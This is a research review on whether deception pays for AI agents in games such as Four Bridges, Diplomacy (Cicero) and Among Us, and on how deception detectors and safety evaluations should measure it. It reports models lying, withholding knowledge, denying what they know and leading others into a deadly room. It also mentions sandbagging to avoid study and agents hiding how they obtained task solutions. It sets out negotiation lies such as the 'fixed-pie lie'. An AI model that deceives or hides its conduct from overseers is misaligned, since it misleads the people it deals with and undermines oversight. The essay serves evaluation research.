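Lying to one agent gains 0.30 apples compared with telling everyone the truth, while staying silent gains 0.23. Lying therefore gains only 0.07 more than silence, and comparing the liar only with the fully open agent would overstate the benefit of lying. Silence is not deception here, because the other agents know they are guessing and form no false belief.

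Lying gains little over silence partly because the liar helps the other two agents avoid the deadly room, so they go to the food more often. If the liar says nothing to them, it averages 1.50, and the lie adds 0.23 over silence.

An agent gains far more by lying about its own room. If all three of the others believe that the room it has picked is the deadly one, they stay away and it always eats two apples, which is the most any agent can get and nearly twice what the fully open agent gets.

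Yet the informed agent may be able to earn two apples honestly. If it truthfully says which room is deadly and which food room it will enter, the other three can each toss a coin to choose between the two remaining food rooms. Each of them is then alone a quarter of the time, has one companion half the time and has two companions a quarter of the time, for an average of one apple. None of them would gain by joining the informed agent, since that would earn them one apple at best. The informed agent has no reason to change its plan either, because it already gets the maximum.

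An agent that tells the best lie therefore gets 0.96 more apples than an honest agent that names only the deadly room, but no more than an honest agent that also announces its own choice to sensible listeners. An experiment that let its honest agents name only the deadly room would overstate the benefit of lying.

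## Games against people

People can remember a broken promise and refuse to cooperate again, which scripted opponents and copies of the agent may not do. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) write in *The Misrepresentation Game* that most people also put considerable weight on honesty and fairness, and readily tell a negotiating partner what they want. Their memory and their dislike of unfair deals should make deception less rewarding, but their openness makes them easier to exploit.

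An agent that has only played against itself may handle people badly. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reports that, according to Meta, an early version of its Diplomacy agent Cicero was so ruthless that people found it hard to work with. This version had trained on games without communication.

### How Cicero decides what to say

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished agent, Cicero. It played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know a program was playing. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%.

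Cicero chooses its moves with a planning module, trained partly by reinforcement learning, that predicts what each player will do. A separately trained language model then writes messages that fit the plan. It learned by imitating messages from about 40,000 human games, and its training never rewarded it for winning.

Cicero gives its language model the move it intends to make on the current turn. This favours honesty, but Cicero can still make false promises. It recalculates its plan after every message, so it may drop a move it has already promised. Its promises about later turns are based on a prediction of what a human player would do. The language model also sometimes contradicts the plan, and a filter for such messages caught only 65% of them in a small test.

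A second filter brings Cicero closer to deception by estimating how the other players would respond to each possible message and discarding messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. If Cicero plans to attack England, the filter would probably discard a message that reveals the attack, because England could then defend itself, but it might let a friendly message through. If the friendly message makes England feel safe, Cicero has chosen it partly for an effect that depends on England's false belief.

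### How often Cicero and people deceived each other

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied 24 games in which two to four players were people and the rest were copies of Cicero. The players exchanged 27,665 messages. The people knew they would face a program, but not which players it controlled. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

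Cicero could not label its own lies, so the researchers trained a program to extract promised moves from messages. They counted a broken commitment whenever the sender did not make the promised moves.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.22% |
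| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.54% |

Each copy of Cicero broke about as many commitments per game as each person did, 1.3 compared with 1.4. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, which is true per message because each copy of Cicero sent about twice as many messages as each person.

The detector also makes many mistakes. When experts checked a sample, only 20 of the 39 messages it had flagged were real cases, and it had missed another 8. It cannot detect a false offer of alliance, because it looks only for specific moves. It also counts honest changes of plan that the sender failed to mention. The detector's figures are therefore weak evidence about whether Cicero or people deceive more.

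The players' own labels are more informative about people. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, roughly a sixfold difference. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient instead gives 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as to each other. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges.

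People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of each other's messages as lies. They caught only 5 of the 45 lies that people told each other. Marking 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about 3. The study did not measure whether the undetected lies helped the liar.

### Whether talking helped Cicero win

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, partly because it held 99 of the 168 seats. If everyone had been equally skilled, it would have won about 14. Still, each copy of Cicero won about 20% of the time, compared with at most 6% for each person. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people who played the same country.

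Persuasion does not seem to explain this advantage. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not planned it before the talks. By this measure, 10.9% of Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade each other.

The researchers tested the value of communication more directly in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. Depending on the game, the three could talk normally, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. Copies that sent only messages about moves earned 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random ones (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

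The experiment supports the view that Cicero wins mainly through strategy, but it has two weaknesses. A benefit of 0.9 supply centres would still matter, because seven players share 34 centres, or about 4.9 each. More importantly, no people took part. Copies of Cicero adopted only 7.0% of each other's suggestions, so talk may have been less useful than it would be against people. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, a University of Southern California news article by Lee, describes these tests without mentioning that Cicero played only itself.

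Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to restrict Cicero's messages in five to ten games against people. This would measure how much Cicero gains from unrestricted messages, including honest ones.

### The claim that Cicero learned to lie

*AI Deception*, by contrast, calls Cicero "an expert liar" and gives examples from its games. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the claim that Cicero engaged in premeditated deception.

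In the most serious example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. *AI Deception* argues that Cicero cannot have just changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before the promise to England.

This is good evidence that Cicero made a promise that conflicted with an existing plan, but weaker evidence that it did so to mislead England. The language model may have contradicted its instructions, or the planning module may have briefly switched to a different move. Comparing the message with Cicero's plan at the time of sending would help settle the question.

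The other examples are weaker evidence of strategic deception. Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to, but this could have been a change of plan. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That was false, but a model trained to imitate human players could write it without any strategic purpose.

*AI Deception* also states that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game in which it misled England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, but it might have won without deception. The transcripts support the claim that Cicero broke promises and made false statements, but not that it learned to do so because deception helped it win. Its language model was never trained with a reward for winning, from which it could have learned this.

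### Estimating what a lie is worth

Cicero's planning module can also help to estimate the value of deception. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues use it to calculate what would happen if players accepted or ignored a proposal, and if the proposer kept or broke its word. They calculate three quantities:

- The bait is what the victim would gain by following the proposal if the proposer kept its word.
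- The switch is what the victim would lose, having followed the proposal, if the proposer broke its word.
- The edge is what the proposer gains when the victim follows the proposal instead of its own plan, while the proposer makes its hidden move.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Austria asks Italy to move an army away and promises support in return. If Austria keeps its promise, Italy's chance of winning is 16% if it agrees and 12% if it follows its own plan, so the bait is 4 points. If Italy agrees and Austria attacks, Italy's chance falls from 16% to 8%, so the switch is 8 points. Austria's chance after attacking is 14% if Italy has moved away and 9% if it has not, so the edge is 5 points.

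The edge nearly measures the gain from deception, but its baseline should be the same proposal made honestly. If honest cooperation would have given Austria a 13% chance, lying gained it only 1 point. The edge also assumes that the victim believes the proposal.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used these quantities to detect lies and did not measure how much liars gained. Their detector caught 19 of 80 human lies in a sample of 1,000 messages, with one false alarm. Averaging the edge across the lies people told and subtracting the value of the best honest alternative would give a rough estimate of what deception is worth in Diplomacy.

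### A lie that makes an unequal deal look fair

Gratch and colleagues studied a negotiating agent whose lies have a more predictable value. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values each piece of fruit at $5. She wants only apples, which she values at $10 each. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets fruit they value at $20.

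Suppose she instead claims to like all the fruit equally. Giving her the three apples and him the three oranges now looks like an even split. She gets $30 and he gets $15, but he believes they did equally well.

The agent generalises this trick. Each side ranks the n items, and its favourite is worth n points, its second favourite n − 1, and so on down to 1. Write aᵢ for the agent's true value for item i, cᵢ for the value it claims, and bᵢ for the other side's value. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the amounts that the two sides receive, the agent chooses its claims to maximise

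Σ aᵢxᵢ,

on condition that the deal looks efficient and that Σ cᵢxᵢ is no greater than Σ bᵢyᵢ. The second condition makes the agent appear to get no more than the other side.

When there is the same amount of each item, the best lie is to claim to rank the items the same way the other side does. Gratch and colleagues call this the "fixed-pie lie" because it makes it seem that neither side can gain unless the other loses. People often assume this about negotiations, so the lie is easier to believe.

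Suppose five items can be divided freely and the two sides rank them in opposite orders. An honest fair deal gives each side 10.5 points. By the formula above, the fixed-pie lie gives the agent 12.75 and leaves the other side with 7.5. The agent therefore gains 2.25 points by lying, and the other side loses 3. Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 pairs of rankings of five items, and lying never did worse.

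That comparison assumes the agent already knows what the other side wants. If it doesn't, it has to ask, and the researchers assume people expect some information in return. For example, the agent asks whether the person prefers apples to oranges, and then claims to have the same preference. In simulations against a truthful opponent, the fixed-pie lie did best once the agent had learned the opponent's full ranking, but honesty sometimes did better when the agent asked fewer questions.

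### How people judged the agent

Gratch and colleagues then asked 75 people to imagine dividing a basket of fruit. Everyone received the same offer, but the opponent's statements about its preferences differed. The ratings in the table are out of 5.

| Opponent | Accepted the offer | Fairness | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Was honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
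| Revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The lie raised acceptance by 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Honesty did not make people trust the opponent more. They could see that an honest opponent was keeping most of the benefit for itself.

This comparison overstates the gain from lying, because an honest negotiator would not have to make such a selfish offer. Suppose the same acceptance rates applied to the apples and oranges. The liar would average $26.40 (88% of $30), and an honest negotiator who demanded all three apples would average $17.40. But an honest negotiator could offer the fair deal instead and get up to $20, so the gain from lying could be as little as $6.40 instead of $9.

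The test also made lying safe, because the participants had nothing at stake and could not make a counteroffer. In a real negotiation, the man could propose that he take the apples and the woman take the oranges. Someone who liked all the fruit equally would have no reason to refuse, so she would have to either accept a deal that is worthless to her or reveal that she had lied. He might also remember the lie if they met again.

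Gratch and colleagues designed this agent to lie. Their results show how well a particular lie could work on people, but not whether an agent trained only to get good deals would discover it.

### Tactics that programs learned

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis et al., 2017) provides some evidence that agents can discover a similar tactic by themselves. Its negotiating programs sometimes feigned interest in an item they did not want and conceded it later. For example, a woman who wants only apples could demand the oranges, then give them up in return for an apple. She loses nothing by conceding them, but the other side may feel obliged to concede something too.

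Examples like these show that the programs used the tactic, but not how much it helped them. As in the trading games, measuring that would require a comparison with programs that had the same training but could not misstate what they wanted.

Keizer and colleagues (2017) tested both persuasion and learned trading policies against people in Settlers of Catan. A persuasive argument can be entirely true, so even a large benefit from persuasion would not show that deception helps. Bakhtin and colleagues note that this study and the one by Lewis and colleagues used simpler settings than Diplomacy, with one human partner and shorter conversations.

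None of these experiments isolates what an agent gains by deceiving people. Researchers could measure this for Cicero by correcting its false promises before people read them, but only in half of its games. The detector found only about two broken commitments to people per game, so the effect on Cicero's results might be small. Reliably detecting a rise in its win rate from 25% to 30% would take about 1,200 games in each condition, and each of Wongkamjan and colleagues' games lasted about three hours.

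## What the results mean for safety evaluations

A safety evaluator may want to know whether an AI system can deceive (capability), whether it deceives when honesty would be enough (propensity), and whether deceiving gets it better results (payoff). A system can score high on one of these and low on another. Its win rate in a bluffing game reflects all three, along with general skill.

### Capability, propensity and payoff

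*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso) uses an Elo rating for impostors to measure how well models can deceive. But the rating also rises when impostors win without fooling anyone, and it can be too low if a model holds back to avoid being studied, which the paper suggests countering with further training. To test capability, evaluators should therefore ask or train the model to deceive, then check whether its listeners end up with false beliefs.

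To measure a model's propensity to deceive, a researcher needs a game in which honesty is also a good strategy. Four Bridges, the game with one deadly room and three food rooms, comes close. The paper *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models, each as the informed agent in 49 games. In its version, an agent that enters the deadly room loses a point. The researchers did not tell any model to deceive. Three other models labelled the messages without knowing the players' roles or the outcome, and fixed rules then sorted each game into a category. Human annotators agreed with the category 85% of the time on a sample of 24 games.

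The informed agent deceived in 73% of the 392 games, under a broad definition that includes withholding information. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of games, and this share varied little with its behavior. Most of the models therefore deceived readily, even though it seems to have gained them little.

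The comparison between honest and deceptive games is confounded because each model chose its own behaviour, so the two sets of games involved different models. Still, the rules could plausibly explain the result. Votes for a room are public and final, so an informed agent can claim a food room by voting early, and the others are then better off choosing a different room.

How often the models deceived also depended on what the other players knew. In another 392 games, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without identifying that agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate fell from 90% to 0%, and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived often. Evaluators who report a model's deception rate should therefore also describe the situation in which they measured it.

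### Deception that the rules allow

Poker players do not wrong each other by bluffing, because they have all agreed to play a game that includes bluffing. One could argue the same of a language model that lies while playing an impostor in a game. On this view, the lie shows that the model understands the game, but little about how it would treat a customer or its developers.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise a similar problem about role play. One of their examples comes from MASK, an honesty test in which the model sometimes plays a character with a reason to lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House, falsely assured the President that the documents there were safe, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count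 the reply as dishonest, although Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. Smith and colleagues also asked several models how plausible such prompts were in real use, and all but one rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

Four Bridges only partly avoids the objection. It does not assign anyone a deceptive role, but its instructions tell every agent to maximise its score and tell the informed agent that its knowledge is secret, which a model could read as a request to keep quiet. In another variation, Casey and colleagues told the informed agent that the deadly room was permanently fatal. This substantially changed the behaviour of only Claude Opus 5, which deceived in 76% of games instead of 100%. The other models may have been indifferent to the harm, or may not have believed that anyone could really die.

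Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that *Among Us* is a good proxy for real-world situations where deception would help an agent reach its goals. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs evidence that agents' behavior in games carries over to other settings.

Experiments with other kinds of training show that narrow training can have broad effects. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises one in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on about 20% of unrelated tasks, compared with none before. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) extended this work to dishonesty and found that models became dishonest when as little as 1% of their training examples were misaligned. However, insecure code harms the person who asked for it, while a bluff harms nobody outside the game, so a model might learn to bluff in games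 and stay honest elsewhere.

Casey and colleagues provide evidence of transfer in the other direction, from honesty training into a game. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that deceived in 86% of games when it was the informed agent. One method, activation steering, pushes the model's internal state towards a pattern associated with honest answers as it writes. At four increasing strengths, it cut the deception rate to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0%. Another method, training the model to prefer honest answers even when its input is slightly distorted, cut the rate to 6%.

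Researchers had developed both methods on scenarios outside games, so the fact that both worked so well here suggests that lying in a game is related to lying elsewhere. But the evidence comes from only one model and two methods based on the same data. The methods may also have made the model more forthcoming in general, which would reduce deception in this game without affecting its willingness to lie for advantage.

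None of these studies ran the most direct test, which is to train a model to deceive in a game and then measure its honesty elsewhere, such as with customers. This test would need a control model that trains on the same game for equally long but can only send honest messages. Without the control, a fall in honesty could be a side effect of the extra training. If only the model that learned to deceive became less honest, that explanation would be much less likely.

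### How the other players affect the score

In Taikun, claims gained the agent nearly 10 percentage points against a scripted opponent that believed them, but could not have helped against one that ignored them. The opponent has a similar influence in games between language models. The models in the main Four Bridges experiment often doubted honest warnings. Even when the informed agent named the deadly room, at least one other agent entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of other games. Agents that voiced doubts about an honest warning entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for agents that did not.

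In the main experiment, somebody entered the deadly room in 88% of the games in which the informed agent was honest. When all the agents knew that one of them was informed, this happened in only 1 of 229 such games. An evaluator who saw only the main experiment might wrongly conclude that honesty makes little difference.

The benefit of deception can change just as sharply. Casey and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B with three copies of Gemma 4, which were less likely to doubt warnings. Qwen got a food room to itself in 80% of games without steering and in 27% with the strongest steering, when it almost always gave an honest warning. If the other three agents all believe a warning and choose at random among the food rooms, the informed agent is alone with probability (2/3)³, or 30%, which is close to the 27% observed. Honesty therefore seems to have lowered Qwen's success rate by about 50 percentage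 points, whereas in the main experiment honest agents did about as well as deceptive ones.

Only part of this difference comes from trust. The copies of Gemma also responded faster than Qwen, so they could act on a warning before Qwen had claimed a room. Evaluators should report details like response speed because they can determine whether deception appears to benefit the deceiver.

Testing a system only before it adapts can miss gains that appear later. In the Bidding Arena of *Evolving Deception*, bidders won far more often after one revision of their instructions, though a change of format may explain some of the increase.

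Testing only after training also has a problem, because the results can depend on when training stops. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded models for winning six such games against fixed opponents. The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward (the share of games won) peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. Testing the model at its peak would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it at the end, so researchers should decide before training when they will test.

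A model with a low win rate may still be able to learn the skills involved. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded one model for working out which side each player was on in the game Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%.

### What a count of false statements leaves out

Four Bridges shows how badly a count of lies can mislead. In the main experiment, only 1 of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 mostly proposed the deadly room to another agent, in 90% and 82% of their games. "You take the room on the left" is a suggestion, so it cannot be false, but it can lead the hearer to believe that the room is safe. (Each game has only one category, so some of these games may also have contained a false statement.)

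When all the agents knew that one of them was informed, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, but the number of games in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42. A researcher who counted only lies would wrongly conclude that deception had become much more common. In 39 of the 42 games, the informed agent denied knowing anything when others asked. Questions seem to have forced agents to either admit what they knew or lie about it, when they might otherwise have misled the others quietly.

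Truthful messages and vague ones can cause the same problem. Nearly all the Taikun agent's claims in the longer experiment were true, and the impostors in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* rarely stated anything as fact.

Silence is harder to score. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares its information nor uses it to help the others, even if its silence gives nobody a false belief. This category also includes endorsing a plan that sends someone else to the deadly room, and Grok 4.6 fell into it in 69% of its games. Leaving the category out would lower Grok's deception rate from 100% to 31%, while Claude Opus 5's would stay at 90% or more. A researcher could settle some of these cases by asking each hearer which room it thinks is deadly, both before and after the informed agent has had a chance to speak.

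Another approach is to define deception by what the speaker knows and does. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes tests in which an adviser deceives by recommending a worse product that pays a higher commission, and a car seller deceives by concealing a known fault. People are also more likely to expect honesty in these situations than in a bluffing game.

### Detectors that read a model's internal state

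A model's internal state might be a better guide to deception than what it says. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, using honest and dishonest texts from outside *Among Us*, then applied the probes to the game.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random deceptive example than to a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One of their probes scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

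These scores are impressive but hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and its deception label nearly matched whether the player was an impostor. The probed model's instructions state its role, so the probe may have detected the impostor role rather than deception in a particular message. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility. The score for lying has a similar problem, because crewmates almost never lied.

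A model's role alone can change how it writes. Cui and colleagues gave models the same public discussion from a game of Werewolf and told them to speak as a villager. Models that were secretly wolves used more words expressing certainty than models that were villagers. A better test of a probe would compare true and false statements by the same impostor, which would keep the role constant.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 messages are deceptive, it flags 90 deceptive messages and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Impostors deceive often, so a detector looks more useful in a game than it might be where deception is rare.

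In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, which a language model often labels with phrases such as "deception and betrayal". The researchers gave models an invented transcript of a game based on Secret Hitler. The model was the hidden leader of one side, and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once, but most of the features labelled as related to deception stayed inactive in Google's Gemma model. Suppressing or strengthening such features in Llama 3.3 did not stop it from lying, although suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

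Whether a model lied at least once is a weak measure because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies 10% of the time has a 19% chance of lying at least once in 2 trials and a 96% chance in 30.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had more success at detection because they chose the features that best separated honest from dishonest answers. One feature for promoting honesty distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.97. Another, labelled as being about deception and lying, scored 0.18, which means it usually ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Labels alone are evidently a poor way to choose features. Steering with the best features did not help in this study either, because small changes had no effect on the impostors and large ones made them hallucinate.

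### Why good test cases are scarce

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can properly evaluate deception detectors yet, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators, but it doesn't meet this definition because it isn't attempting to. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One way to test this is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

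By this standard, the trained agent in Taikun is more like the dog. It kept no record of what its opponent believed or even of what it had said itself, so it could not adjust its claims to the opponent's beliefs. A researcher could test a language model for this ability by changing what the hearer already knows and checking whether the model adjusts its message accordingly.

Another difficulty is that a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had trouble getting it to admit otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere. Games have an advantage here because the program running them assigns the roles and rooms, so a researcher knows exactly what each player has been told.

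Smith and colleagues doubt that any workaround is sufficient. A researcher could use a model's written reasoning to label its deception, but would miss any deception the model does not write down. A researcher could also try to detect known falsehoods, and Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions to expose a model that has misled someone without lying. The denials in Four Bridges suggest that questions can expose such a model, although a detector would still have to recognise the denials as lies.

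Subtler forms of deception have the fewest examples. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in models that use software tools. It had too few real cases of concealment and equivocation, so it added dialogues invented by Gemini. A probe trained on these could learn to recognise Gemini's portrayal of deception rather than real deception.

### What current tests cover

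According to Casey and colleagues, most common tests of honesty give one model a single prompt that pressures it to be dishonest. Smith and colleagues note that xAI uses one such test, MASK, in its Risk Management Framework. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they cannot show how a model behaves once other agents question it, believe it or learn from its lies.

Groups of agents have already misbehaved outside games. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, into about 1,200 agents that coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Some of them tested ways to hide how they had obtained solutions to their tasks. Games with several players are one of the few ways to study such behaviour under controlled conditions, provided that the design separates the effect of deception from other factors.

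### A design for measuring the payoff

A suitable experiment would vary what the agent may say, whom it plays and whether it has had a chance to learn:

- **Messages.** One agent may say anything. The other may speak honestly or stay silent, and a program blocks any message that is false or would mislead the hearer. Forcing this agent to disclose everything would be a mistake, because silence can be worth more than disclosure, as the calculations for Four Bridges showed.
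- **Opponents.** One opponent is credulous and never changes. The other is adaptive, and starts from the same point against each agent.
- **Learning.** Each agent plays a set of test games before training and another after a fixed amount of training. Both agents train under their own message rules.

This gives eight conditions. The win rates below are invented.

| | Credulous, before | Credulous, after | Adaptive, before | Adaptive, after |
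|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages only | 50% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Free messages | 51% | 62% | 50% | 53% |
| Deception gain (points) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who tested agents only before training would conclude that deception hardly matters. Testing them after training, but only against the credulous opponent, would show a 10-point gain from deception, most of which disappears against an opponent that learns.

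The same games can provide evidence about capability and propensity. If the trained agent's messages give the credulous opponent false beliefs, the agent is able to deceive at least that opponent. If it keeps deceiving an adaptive opponent even though it gains almost nothing by doing so, the payoff does not explain its behaviour. The agent may have a lasting tendency to deceive, or training may not yet have removed a useless habit.

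### How many games the design needs

The number of games needed in each condition to detect a change in win rate from p₁ to p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a change from 50% to 54%, the bracket is 0.4984 and the denominator is 0.0016, so n is about 2,450.

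| Change in win rate | Games per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 54% | 2,450 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |

Many experiments with language models are far smaller. Three runs of the Bidding Arena's 50 contests give 150 sessions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of nearly 6 points. An experiment of this size would detect a true gain of 4 points only about one time in ten.

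Comparing two gains takes even more games, because each gain is a difference between two win rates. A researcher would need about 4,900 games in each of four conditions to detect that deception raises the win rate by 4 percentage points more against a credulous opponent than against an adaptive one. Using the same starting positions for both agents can reduce this number. If the results of matched games have a correlation of 0.5, half as many games are enough.

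Playing more games with each agent cannot make up for training too few agents. If the true win rates of agents trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 4-point gain takes about 25 separately trained agents per condition, even if each plays enough games to measure its win rate exactly. Training that many agents may be practical for a small trading game but not for a large language model.

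Measuring a model's propensity to deceive in a given game often takes much less data than measuring whether deception helps it win, because models can differ so much in how often they deceive. With 49 games, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Terra's deception rate of 6% runs from 2% to 17%, which is enough to distinguish it from GPT-5.6 Sol at 90%.
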